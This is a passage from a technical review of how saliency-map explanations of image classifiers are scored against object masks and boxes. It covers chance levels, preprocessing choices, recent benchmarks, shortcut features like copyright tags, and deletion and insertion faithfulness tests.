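Average precision combines all the thresholds. Lowering the threshold step by step, the evaluator records the precision $p_k$ and the recall $r_k$, which is the fraction of the object that is above the threshold, and calculates

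$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (r_k - r_{k-1})\, p_k.$$

At a threshold of 3, the example map has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6. At a threshold of 1, the precision is 20/44 = 0.45 and the recall is 1. The average precision is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.78. Joining the two points with a straight line, another common way to measure the area under the curve, would give 0.89. The results differ this much because the example has so many ties.

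*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), a toolkit for testing saliency methods on time series, includes the area under this curve and the area under the ROC curve. The ROC area is the probability that a random object pixel scores higher than a random background pixel, with ties counting as half. It is high in the example, at 0.94, mainly because 56 of the 80 background pixels are zero and so are easy to outscore. Like rank accuracy, both areas depend only on the order of the pixels' scores.

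### Comparing averages

The difference in mean saliency compares a typical object pixel with a typical background pixel:

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} R_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N - |M|}\sum_{i \notin M} R_i$$

In the example, the difference between the two means is 44/20 − 24/80 = 2.2 − 0.3 = 1.9. This number has little meaning by itself, because multiplying the map by 10 would change it to 19. Averaging also hides variation within each region, so one very bright pixel in the object can give the same result as an object that is moderately bright throughout.

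Two simple measures remove the scale. Baer's toolkit includes one from eye-tracking research, which subtracts the mean of the whole map from the mean on the object and divides by the map's standard deviation. In the example, this gives (2.2 − 0.68)/0.97 = 1.57. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) divides the mean on the background by the mean on the object, which gives 0.3/2.2 = 0.14. A low value suggests that the network relies on the object, and a high value suggests that it relies on context. This ratio is older than the object share, and the 2015 paper calculated it with boxes.

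| Metric | Example map | Even map |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, ties broken at random | hit | hit 20% of the time |
| Object share | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Rank accuracy, K = 20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| IoU at half the maximum | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Average precision | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Difference in mean saliency | 1.9 | 0 |

### The chance level

The right-hand column shows what a map scores when it contains no information about the object. For the object share this is easy to derive. If every pixel has the same saliency $c$, then

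$$\text{object share} = \frac{c\,|M|}{c\,N} = \frac{|M|}{N},$$

which is the fraction of the image that the object covers, here 20/100 = 0.20.

A random map has the same expected share. If the values are random and non-negative, and no pixel is more likely than another to be bright, then each pixel has the same expected fraction of the total. The $N$ fractions add up to one, so each expected fraction is $1/N$, and the object's $|M|$ pixels together have an expected share of $|M|/N$, regardless of how the values are distributed.

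An object share of 0.65 therefore has to be compared with the chance level. The chance level is about 0.45 for the average Oxford-IIIT pet, so 0.65 is not much better than chance. For a ship that covers 2% of the picture, 0.65 is more than 30 times the chance level. Using bounding boxes instead of masks raises the chance level, which more than tripled on the ImageNet-S images that Nishankar and colleagues measured.

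Dividing the object share by the chance level gives the ratio to chance:

$$\frac{\text{object share}}{|M|/N} = \frac{0.647}{0.20} = 3.2$$

This is also the mean saliency on the object divided by the mean over the whole image, 2.2/0.68 ≈ 3.2. A value of 3.2 means that the average object pixel has 3.2 times as much saliency as the average pixel in the image.

The ratio favours small objects because its maximum is $N/|M|$, which is 5 in the example, 50 for an object that covers 2% of the picture, and only 2.2 for the average pet. A map that lies entirely on the average pet therefore scores lower than the example map, which has 35% of its saliency in the background. A map with only 10% of its saliency on the object that covers 2% of the picture still has a ratio of 5.

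Small objects also dominate an average of these ratios. Suppose the object covers 2% of one picture and the object share is 0.20, so the ratio is 10. In a second picture, the object covers 50% and the share is 0.50, so the ratio is 1. The average ratio is 5.5, which suggests strong localisation. Dividing the average share by the average chance level instead gives 0.35/0.26 = 1.3.

An alternative is to rescale the share so that chance is 0 and a perfect map is 1:

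$$\frac{\text{object share} - |M|/N}{1 - |M|/N} = \frac{0.647 - 0.20}{0.80} = 0.56$$

The perfect pet map now scores 1, and the map with 10% of its saliency on the 2% object scores 0.08. Small objects no longer have an advantage, but they may now score too low because a coarse map inevitably spreads beyond a small object. The safest option is to report both the object share and the chance level, separately for small and large objects.

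Some evaluators exclude images that make the test too easy, or score difficult ones separately. *Score-CAM* removed images in which the object filled more than half the frame. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reported separate scores for a difficult subset, in which the target class covered less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class was present. *SS-CAM* (2020) used *Score-CAM*'s formula on 2,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. If these included images with large objects like those *Score-CAM* removed, the chance level was higher, and the two papers' scores are not comparable.

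An even map is also a weak baseline. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, and always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% in the pointing game on the 2007 VOC pictures. A fixed map that is bright in the middle will therefore often score higher than $|M|/N$, although it, like the even map, contains no information about the particular picture.

### How preprocessing changes the score

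The object share assumes that no saliency is negative, but many methods produce negative values. In LRP, for example, a negative value marks evidence against the class. Suppose that 12 of the 24 background pixels with a saliency of 1 in the example had −1 instead. The object share then depends on what the evaluator does with the signs:

| Treatment | Saliency on object / total | Object share |
|---|---|---|
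| Min-max scaling | 64 / 144 | 0.44 |
| Absolute values | 44 / 68 | 0.65 |
| Positive values only | 44 / 56 | 0.79 |
| Squared values | 116 / 140 | 0.83 |
| Signs left as they are | 44 / 44 | 1.00 |

Keeping the signs is an error because positive and negative values cancel in the sum. If the object's values summed to 44 and all 24 background pixels had −1, the "share" would be 44/(44 − 24) = 2.2, which is more than the whole map.

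Whether to use absolute values or only positive ones depends on what is being measured. *Attribution Through the Decoder* uses absolute values because it tests where a map is strong, whatever the direction. *Analyzing Classifiers* keeps only the positive values, which makes sense for finding evidence in favour of a class. For plain gradients, absolute values are better, because the sign only indicates whether making a pixel brighter or darker would raise the score. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) also reports the positive saliency inside the box as a fraction of the absolute saliency there. That fraction can be 1 even if nearly all the saliency lies outside the box.

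Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so that the map runs from 0 to 1. This doesn't change the object share if the lowest value is already 0. In the signed example, the lowest value is −1, so the scaling adds 1 to every pixel before dividing, and pixels that had no saliency now have some. If just one background pixel had a saliency of −10 instead of 0, the object share after min-max scaling would be 0.24, close to chance. Dividing by the largest absolute value, as in *Playing the Network Backward*, avoids this problem because pixels with a saliency of 0 stay at 0.

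The same thing happens whenever a map contains a constant offset. If we add a constant $c$ to every pixel of the original example, the object share becomes

$$\frac{44 + 20c}{68 + 100c},$$

which approaches 0.20 as $c$ grows. With $c$ = 2 it has already fallen from 0.65 to 0.31. The IoU at half the maximum falls from 0.60 to 0.45, because the pixels that had a saliency of 1 are now above the threshold. The pointing game, rank accuracy, average precision and the difference in means stay the same.

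Squaring a map instead raises the object share in the example, because it gives bright pixels more weight and the brightest ones are on the object. If the brightest pixels were in the background, squaring would lower the share. Once the signs have been removed, squaring doesn't change the order of the pixels, so it doesn't affect rank accuracy.

Many methods give each pixel one value per colour channel, so there is also a choice of how to combine these values. If they are 3, −2 and −1, their sum is 0, the largest absolute value is 3 and the sum of the absolute values is 6. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on which way to use, so they tried ten and reported the best one for each combination of saliency method and metric. This prevents a poor choice from lowering a method's score, but someone without masks would not know which choice was best.

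### Averaging over many pictures

For a whole dataset, an evaluator can either calculate the share for each picture and average the shares, or add up the saliency from all the pictures first and calculate one share. Suppose the example map is one of two, and the other has a total saliency of 680, of which 68 is on the object. The shares are 0.65 and 0.10, with an average of 0.37. Adding up the saliency first gives (44 + 68)/(68 + 680) = 0.15, because the second map has ten times as much saliency. Averaging per picture is normally better, since the scale of a gradient map can vary a lot between pictures for reasons unrelated to location. *Attribution Through the Decoder* explicitly averages per picture so that no image dominates.

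For IoU, pooling favours large objects instead. Suppose one map highlights 4,500 pixels of a 5,000-pixel object, another highlights 10 pixels of a 100-pixel object, and neither highlights anything else. Their IoUs are 0.90 and 0.10, which average 0.50. Pooling the pixels gives 4,510/5,100 = 0.88, so the failure on the small object barely lowers the score.

The pointing game normally calculates a hit rate for each class and then averages these rates. If the hit rate is 50% on 900 pictures of people and 90% on 100 pictures of boats, the class average is 70%, although only 54% of all the pictures are hits. The class average is useful if boats matter as much as people.

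Grad-CAM sometimes returns an empty map, with zeros everywhere, for which the object share is 0/0. Arras and colleagues discarded these maps. The formula in *Attribution Through the Decoder* adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so an empty map would score 0. If one map in ten is empty and the others average 0.65, the overall average is 0.65 under the first approach and 0.59 under the second. Studies should report the number of empty maps in either case, because a method that often returns them is less useful.

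### Which class does the map explain?

A saliency map is computed for one class, and the evaluator has to choose which. The original pointing game uses the true label, and *There and Back Again* makes a separate map for every class present in the picture. Arras and colleagues use the class the network predicts. The choice makes no difference when the network is right.

When a network misclassifies an image, the share on the object can depend on whether the saliency map explains the predicted class or the true class. *Score-CAM* describes a picture labelled "bicycle" that a network classified as "person". The map for "person" shows what led to the mistake. If that map lies on the rider and the mask marks the bicycle, the share is low. The map for "bicycle" could lie on the bicycle and have a high share, even though the network did not predict that class. To find out whether a network's decisions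 rely on the object, an evaluator should therefore explain the predicted class. The true class is more suitable for testing whether a saliency method can find a named object.

A saliency map can also change depending on whether the method uses the class score or the class probability. In a picture of a dog and a cat, the *Score-CAM* map for "cat" highlighted both animals when the method used raw scores, and mainly the cat when it used probabilities. These two maps would have very different shares inside a mask of the cat.

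Some evaluations, such as *SUNY* (2023), avoid the choice by leaving out misclassified pictures. This removes the pictures in which reliance on the background harmed classification most. In Roder and Schweighofer's test on Waterbirds, it would remove about 6% of the pictures overall and 25% of those in the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

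## How well do saliency maps score, compared with chance?

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a benchmark in which Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on three networks when the target was a bounding box. When they measured the share of the saliency map inside the object's exact mask, no method averaged more than 0.60. These scores are hard to interpret without their chance levels, which were about 0.6 for the boxes and 0.18 for the masks.

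### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues used the same 1,000 ImageNet-S validation images throughout and explained the class each network predicted. Six of the 13 methods use the gradient at the pixels. They include the plain gradient map, Input×Gradient (which multiplies the gradient by the pixel values), SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the picture) and VarGrad (which takes their variance). Two more are Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, which weights each cell of the grid separately. Occlusion, RISE and LIME hide parts of the picture and record how the output changes. The last two methods trace attention, the step in which the patches of a transformer exchange information, and ran on only one network, ViT-B/16.

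Six of the eight networks are transformers of various designs, ResNet-50 is convolutional, and MobileViT-v2 mixes convolutions with attention. The table shows three of the methods, with the pointing-game score in the box columns and the object share in the mask columns.

| Network | Grad-CAM, box | VarGrad, box | Gradient, box | Grad-CAM, mask | VarGrad, mask | Gradient, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
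| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
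| Random point or map | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, so a random point often hit them. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92, so the box test hardly distinguishes them. When the methods were scored against the masks instead, Grad-CAM lost most of its lead, and VarGrad equaled or beat it on five of the eight networks.

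Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance was largely due to the use of boxes. However, they changed the metric as well as the target, and the two metrics can give different scores even with the same masks. *Playing the Network Backward* used exact masks for both metrics, and on ViT-B/16 it found that LRP-γ, a version of LRP, scored 0.87 in the pointing game but had an object share of 0.64. The two metrics can also rank methods differently. In *READ* (2026), a study of saliency maps for video, one method's peak fell inside the annotated boxes more often, while another method had more of its positive saliency there.

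Object shares can exceed 0.60. The best map in *Playing the Network Backward* reached 0.71 on ViT-B/16 and 0.72 on ResNet-50, using 565 ImageNet-S images from 50 classes. Its settings had been tuned on 50 other images, whereas Nishankar and colleagues did not search for the best layer or settings. The images may also have been easier, because the plain gradient map scored 0.41 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.30 in the August benchmark.

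### Why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT

Grad-CAM did worst on the two EfficientViT networks, which use linear attention. Ordinary attention computes a weight for every pair of patches and uses a softmax to make each patch's weights add up to one, so the computation grows with the square of the number of patches. Linear attention replaces the softmax with a formula that makes the computation grow only in proportion to the number of patches.

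Nishankar and colleagues point to evenly spread features as the reason Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. On 20 images, they divided the standard deviation of feature strength across the grid cells by the mean, and got 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin-B. Grad-CAM is a weighted sum of the last feature maps, so if they are nearly flat, small differences determine where the peak lands, and it often lands in a corner or on the background. A coarser grid can't explain the failure, because both models' last feature maps have 7 × 7 cells.

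Nishankar and colleagues attribute the flatness to every location in EfficientViT receiving information from the whole picture. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same is true of ViT-B/16, where Grad-CAM scored 0.93. They also tried only one layer per network, and the choice of layer can matter a lot. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, two older methods produced meaningless maps at one of the last layers of a network, although they had worked at earlier ones.

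*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that even a faithful map will score badly if the classifier uses the surrounding context. The use of context alone can't explain Grad-CAM's share of 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2, because VarGrad had a share of 0.57 on the same network and pictures.

### Do the rankings carry over?

Nishankar and colleagues also ranked the methods on each network and compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation averaged 0.35 over all pairs of networks (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48) and was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. A method that does well on one network is therefore only a little more likely to do well on another.

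Near-ties probably explain some of the disagreement. Four methods scored 0.97 or 0.98 on ResNet-50, so their order is close to arbitrary. SmoothGrad had the best average rank across the networks, but its lead was statistically significant only over the plain gradient and Input×Gradient, not over Grad-CAM.

### What needs checking in the benchmark

Nishankar and colleagues used a single random seed, although SmoothGrad, VarGrad and RISE all depend on random numbers. They tested one trained copy of each network, and the networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the effects of size and design are hard to separate. They calculated the object share for only six of the 13 methods, so the finding that no object share exceeds 0.60 doesn't cover the other seven, which include Occlusion, LIME and AttnLRP. The paper mentions the computing time the slower methods need, but the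 box scores had already required maps from all of them.

Grad-CAM++ divides by a quantity that can come close to zero, and in a rerun it failed to produce a usable map on MaxViT-S for 78 of 100 images. Its published share of 0.43 on that network is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the maps behind it were usable and how the rest were handled in the average.

The gap between the average box and mask areas, 0.59 and 0.18, is also suspicious, and the paper does not explain it. Random points hit the boxes 61% of the time, so the boxes really were that large. Pictures with several classes can't be the main reason, since they make up only 9% of Gao and colleagues' validation images. If the mask filled 60% of its box in all the other pictures, the average box there would cover about 30% of the picture. Even if every box in the remaining 9% covered the whole picture, the overall average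 would be only 0.36.

Several objects of the same class, or thin or scattered shapes, could enlarge the boxes. Errors in the masks or the code could too, because one stray pixel in a corner can stretch a box across the picture while adding almost nothing to the mask. The code might also have included pixels marked "ignore" in the boxes but not in the masks. Plotting the pictures with the largest gaps between box and mask would probably reveal the cause. If the boxes are wrong, correcting them will change the pointing-game scores and their chance level, but not the object shares.

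Of the 55 published box scores for the five networks from PVT-v2 to EfficientViT-B2, 53 are even hundredths, such as 0.62 or 0.88. About half should be odd if each score uses 1,000 images, but all would be even with 50 images, because each image would change the score by 0.02. Nishankar and colleagues state that every score uses 1,000 images, and they plan to release the results for each image, which would show how many were used. If some scores come from 50 images, a perfect 1.00 is compatible with a true hit rate of 94%, and a score near 0.55 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

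### Centre bias

A random point is an easy baseline to beat because photographers tend to centre the object. Gao and colleagues overlaid the ImageNet-S masks and found that the objects were concentrated around the centre of the image. They found the same pattern in COCO and Open Images, two other large photograph collections.

In the original pointing-game paper, *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, always choosing the centre of the picture scored 69.5% on the 2007 VOC pictures. An early version of LRP scored lower than this on one of the networks, at 68.1%. (Later versions are much better, and LRP-γ was among the strongest methods in *Playing the Network Backward*.) The best method in 2016 scored 85.1%, only about 16 percentage points above the centre. The gap grew to about 30 points on the difficult subset of smaller objects, where the centre scored 42.6% and the best method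 72.3%. On COCO, the centre scored 27.7% and the best method 53.8%. Part of the drop from VOC to COCO is probably due to the annotations, since the VOC test used boxes and the COCO test used masks.

The August 2026 benchmark has no centre baseline, but a rough calculation shows how much one could matter. Take a 224 × 224 picture with a disc that covers 18% of it, which means a radius $R$ of about 54 pixels. Let the map be a Gaussian blob in the middle of the picture, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 56 pixels, a quarter of the picture's width. If the disc is also in the middle, the object share is

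$$\frac{1 - e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2}}{0.91} = \frac{0.37}{0.91} = 0.40,$$

where 0.91 is the fraction of the blob that fits inside the picture. If we move the disc sideways by a quarter of the picture's width, the share falls to 0.27. If we also move it down by the same distance, into a corner, the share is 0.18, which is the chance level.

The blob therefore scores well above chance for central objects and no worse than chance for this one in the corner. The plain gradient map had a share below 0.40 on five of the eight networks, and Grad-CAM's share on EfficientViT-B2 was 0.27. Real objects vary in size and position, so finding out which methods beat the blob would require a calculation on the actual pictures.

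Research on human gaze has the same problem, because people tend to look at the middle of a picture. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) uses a centred Gaussian of the same relative width as its baseline. It also reports a corrected score that tests whether a map ranks the places people looked in that picture above the places people looked in other pictures. Both sets are mostly central, so a map doesn't score higher just for being bright in the middle. An evaluator could do the same with masks by comparing a picture's object pixels with its background pixels at places where other pictures have objects.

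Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, show that comparing a saliency map with a centred blob can change the conclusion. They tested saliency maps for a network that detects AI-generated photographs, using 368 pictures in which an AI tool had edited one region. Their own map had the highest average precision for finding that region, but a blob in the centre did about equally well. Deleting the areas their map highlighted lowered the network's score more than deleting random areas did, but deleting the area under the blob did not. They recommend comparing every map with the best of several trivial ones, including a random map, a centred blob and a map of the picture's edges.

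### Concept models change places

A ranking of networks can also depend on the saliency method. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six concept bottleneck models built on ResNet-50, which first predict concepts such as "beak" or "wheel" and then predict the class from those concepts alone. It averaged its results over three training runs.

For each concept, Alshami and colleagues made saliency maps with Grad-CAM, Input×Gradient and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by a finer gradient-based map. They calculated the share of positive saliency inside the annotated region. The table gives the average over the six models. The chance level is the average mask area in the training pictures. For CUB, the mask covers the whole bird.

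| Dataset | Chance level | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| PartImageNet | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Alshami and colleagues conclude that the models localise concepts poorly, even though most of them predict over 95% of the concepts correctly. The Grad-CAM share is about five times as high on CUB as on Pascal-Part, but much of that difference is due to CUB's larger masks. The datasets differ less relative to chance, as the share is 2.8 times the chance level on CUB and 1.2 times on Pascal-Part.

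The ranking of the six models depended on the saliency method. On Pascal-Part, the rankings from Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM had a Spearman correlation of 0.94, which is unsurprising because Guided Grad-CAM includes Grad-CAM. The correlation between the Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient rankings was −0.37. The model MCBM ranked last with Grad-CAM and first with Input×Gradient.

The negative correlation may be mostly noise, since the Input×Gradient scores on Pascal-Part ranged only from 0.048 to 0.059, around chance. The CUB result is more worrying because the correlation between the same two methods was −0.03 even though all the scores there are well above chance. With only six models, these correlations are imprecise, and a value below about 0.89 is not significantly different from zero at the usual 5% level. Even so, they give little reason to trust a ranking from one saliency method.

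### Comparing networks by their maps

The same problem affects the ordinary classifiers in the August benchmark. MaxViT-S ranks first of the eight networks by Grad-CAM's object share but sixth by VarGrad's, while EfficientViT-B2 ranks last by Grad-CAM's and second by VarGrad's. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published shares, is −0.17. The VarGrad and plain gradient rankings agree much better, with a correlation of 0.81, but both methods use the same kind of gradient, so the plain gradient adds little independent evidence.

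A difference in object share between two networks can therefore come from how the saliency method works on each design, even if both networks rely on the object equally. Using networks of the same design removes one source of error, but the concept models all used a ResNet-50 and their ranking still changed. It is safer to use several unrelated saliency methods and trust only differences that appear with all of them.

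ResNet-50 has a higher object share than Swin-B with all six methods that Nishankar and colleagues scored using masks, although the difference ranges from 0.01 with Grad-CAM++ to 0.19 with VarGrad. Which of MaxViT-S and EfficientViT-B2 scores higher depends on the method. MaxViT-S is ahead by 0.33 with Grad-CAM, while EfficientViT-B2 is ahead by 0.13 with VarGrad.

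## If saliency falls off the object, is the map wrong or the network?

When saliency falls off the object, the network may be relying on the background, as the map shows, or it may be relying on the object and the map is wrong. Saliency on the object is also ambiguous, because the map may be wrong about a network that relies on the background.

| | Saliency mostly on the object | Saliency mostly on the background |
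|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the object | The map is right. Example: a neural network that recognised horses by the horse and its rider | The map is wrong. Example: the imagined ship network with ship and water swapped, so that the ship decides the label but the gradient lies on the water |
| Network relies on the background | The map is wrong. Example: the original ship network, where the water decides the label but the gradient lies on the ship | The map is right. Example: an older classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag |

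A mask shows whether a saliency map falls on the object, but not whether the network relied on the object. Testing that takes another experiment, such as removing the background and running the network again. A map that highlights the middle of every picture is often right by luck.

A low object share is stronger evidence that a network relies on the background when the saliency method is wrong less often. Suppose 20 out of 100 networks rely on the background, and a method gives a low share for 18 of them but also for 32 of the 80 that rely on the object. Only 18 of the 50 networks with low shares, or 36%, then rely on the background. If the method were wrong about only 8 of the 80, the figure would be 18 out of 26, or 69%. Masks alone can't provide these error rates. Estimating them requires networks whose evidence is already known, so some benchmarks plant the evidence.

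### Horses with a copyright tag

The best-known case of a map correctly showing that a classifier relied on something other than the object comes from *Analyzing Classifiers*. *Analyzing Classifiers* compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on the 2007 VOC pictures. Fisher vectors are an older technique that summarises small local patterns from the whole picture in one long list of numbers, which a linear classifier then uses. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher classifier. In an example picture, the LRP map for the network lay on the horse, while the map for the Fisher classifier lay almost entirely in the bottom-left corner, on a copyright tag.

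The pictures came from an automatic search of the photo site Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the participants of the contest noticed the tags for many years. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting it out significantly weakened the Fisher classifier's decision but hardly affected the network's. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse". The map led the researchers to the tag, but the evidence that the classifier relied on it comes from these edits.

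*Analyzing Classifiers* also measured the use of context for each of the 20 VOC classes, using its outside-inside ratio $\mu$, the mean relevance outside the bounding box divided by the mean inside it. A ratio of 1 is the chance level. If the box covers a fraction $a$ of the picture, the ratio corresponds to an object share of

$$\frac{a}{a + \mu(1 - a)}.$$

For a box that covers 40% of the picture, a ratio of 0.28 means a share of 0.70, and a ratio of 1.08 means a share of 0.38, slightly below the 0.40 expected by chance.

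| Class | Ratio, Fisher | Ratio, network | Average precision, Fisher | Average precision, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 | 71% | 77% |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 | 79% | 88% |
| Bird | 0.61 | 0.17 | 46% | 81% |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 | 52% | 51% |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 | 80% | 82% |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 | 50% | 74% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 0.43 | 0.30 | 56% | 72% |

For boats, most of the Fisher classifier's relevance was on the water, and the paper predicted that the classifier would do much worse on boats out of the water. The network used less context on average, but it used more than the Fisher classifier for 8 of the 20 classes.

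The ratio for horses is surprisingly low, at 0.40, which is slightly below the Fisher classifier's average. Anyone who looked only at the ratios would have investigated boats, aeroplanes and birds, and probably ignored horses. Most horse pictures don't have the tag, which dilutes its effect on the class average. For example, if the ratio were 1.0 for the fifth of pictures with a tag and 0.25 for the rest, the average would be 0.40. The position of the relevance was much more informative than its amount, because the average map for horses was bright in one corner.

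The network in the 2019 study also used a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar maps automatically, with a method they call SpRAy, and found that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that made the pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output, but the researchers had missed the network's use of it when they inspected the maps by eye. In the 2016 paper, aeroplanes had the network's lowest ratio, 0.09. The two papers may have used differently trained networks, so it is uncertain whether the ratio was also this low for the network with the shortcut.

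### Deletion, insertion and region removal

Someone has to suspect a tag before they can cut it out by hand. Three automated tests use the saliency map to choose what to remove.

The deletion test replaces pixels step by step, from the most to the least salient, and records the probability of the class after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. The region-removal test, IROF, divides the picture into regions of similar pixels, ranks them by mean saliency, and removes them one at a time. Its score is higher when the probability falls faster.

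These tests can disagree about the same map. For example, a picture might be divided into five equal strips, one containing a ship's hull and another containing water. The network gives "ship" a probability of 0.9 when the hull or the water is present, and 0.1 when neither is. One map puts nearly all its saliency on the hull and ranks the water last, while another splits its saliency equally between the two.

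| | Object share | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map on the hull | about 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Map on hull and water | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

For the hull map, the deletion test removes the hull first, but the probability stays at 0.9 until the water disappears in the last step. The insertion test restores the hull first, and the probability rises to 0.9 immediately. The hull is therefore enough for the label but not necessary. The map with half the object share has the same insertion score and a much better deletion score, because it includes both the hull and the water.

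### Better localisation, mixed faithfulness

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) applied all three tests to networks that distinguish three types of brain tumour. The dataset has 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, with tumour masks drawn by radiologists. They compared ordinary training with Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which adds a penalty if the network's Grad-CAM map doesn't change in the same way as the scan when the scan is flipped or cropped. The training doesn't use the tumour masks.

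| | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Object share | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

CGC puts more of the saliency on the tumours, but its effect on measured faithfulness is mixed. The insertion score improves, the deletion score gets worse and the region-removal score stays the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation does not show better faithfulness, and that researchers should report the two separately. The evidence that faithfulness changed in either direction is weak, because the insertion and deletion scores each changed by 0.05, their standard deviations across the five test groups were 0.06 to 0.07, and the study used only one random seed.

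The two changes may come from the network rather than the maps. If the network CGC produces stays more confident when part of the scan is missing, both areas will increase, whatever the order of the pixels. Removing pixels from the scans in random order and testing both networks on them would show how much of the difference comes from the network.

The ordinary network classified 95% of the pituitary tumours correctly, but only 3% of the saliency was on the tumour. The map did very well on deletion (0.07) and region removal (0.91), as we would expect if it were faithful to a network that relies on something other than the tumour. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work in which the tumour type in this dataset could be predicted from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice, without the tumour itself.

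However, the insertion score for pituitary tumours was only 0.43. For meningiomas, another type of tumour, the ordinary network had the opposite pattern, with a good insertion score (0.96) and a poor deletion score (0.69). This could happen if the network labels nearly blank scans "meningioma". The probability of "pituitary" would then fall sharply after almost any deletion, so even a meaningless map would get a good deletion score. Akter and colleagues say their results do not establish whether the network used evidence outside the tumour.

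The coarseness of Grad-CAM could also partly explain the low share. At a resolution of 384 × 384 pixels, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 12 × 12 cells. *SVD-Fusion CAM* estimates that maps benefit from finer layers when the target covers fewer than about four cells, or 2.8% of such a scan. In the brain MRI dataset it used, tumours cover only a few percent of the image. Akter and colleagues do not give the average tumour area, so the chance level for their object shares is unknown.

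### Altered pictures are unfamiliar pictures

All three tests give the network pictures unlike those in its training data. If the probability falls after a deletion, the deletion may have removed evidence the network used, or the blank patches themselves may have caused the drop.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the replacement value matters, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When they replaced patches with a value far darker than anything in the scans, the deletion area was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for a random order, so the Grad-CAM map seemed almost useless. When they instead hid the patches by blocking attention to them, the area for the random order rose to 0.512, while Grad-CAM's was 0.336, so the dark patches had apparently disrupted the network wherever they were.

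The choice also affected individual methods. HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients, was slightly worse than random with dark patches and clearly better than random with blocked attention. Poolpol and colleagues prefer blocking attention, but it only works for transformers. Their network was correct for 57% of the test scans, so the results may differ for more accurate networks.

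Poolpol and colleagues also mention a benchmark that removes the salient pixels and retrains the network, so that it has been trained on images with gaps. But the retrained network can learn to use other evidence, so this doesn't directly test what the original network relied on. Comparing against pixels deleted or inserted in random order takes less compute than retraining, and every deletion or insertion score should come with this comparison. Adding noise to the whole object or the whole background is another way to test the network, and it doesn't require a saliency map.

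### Chest X-rays and radiologists

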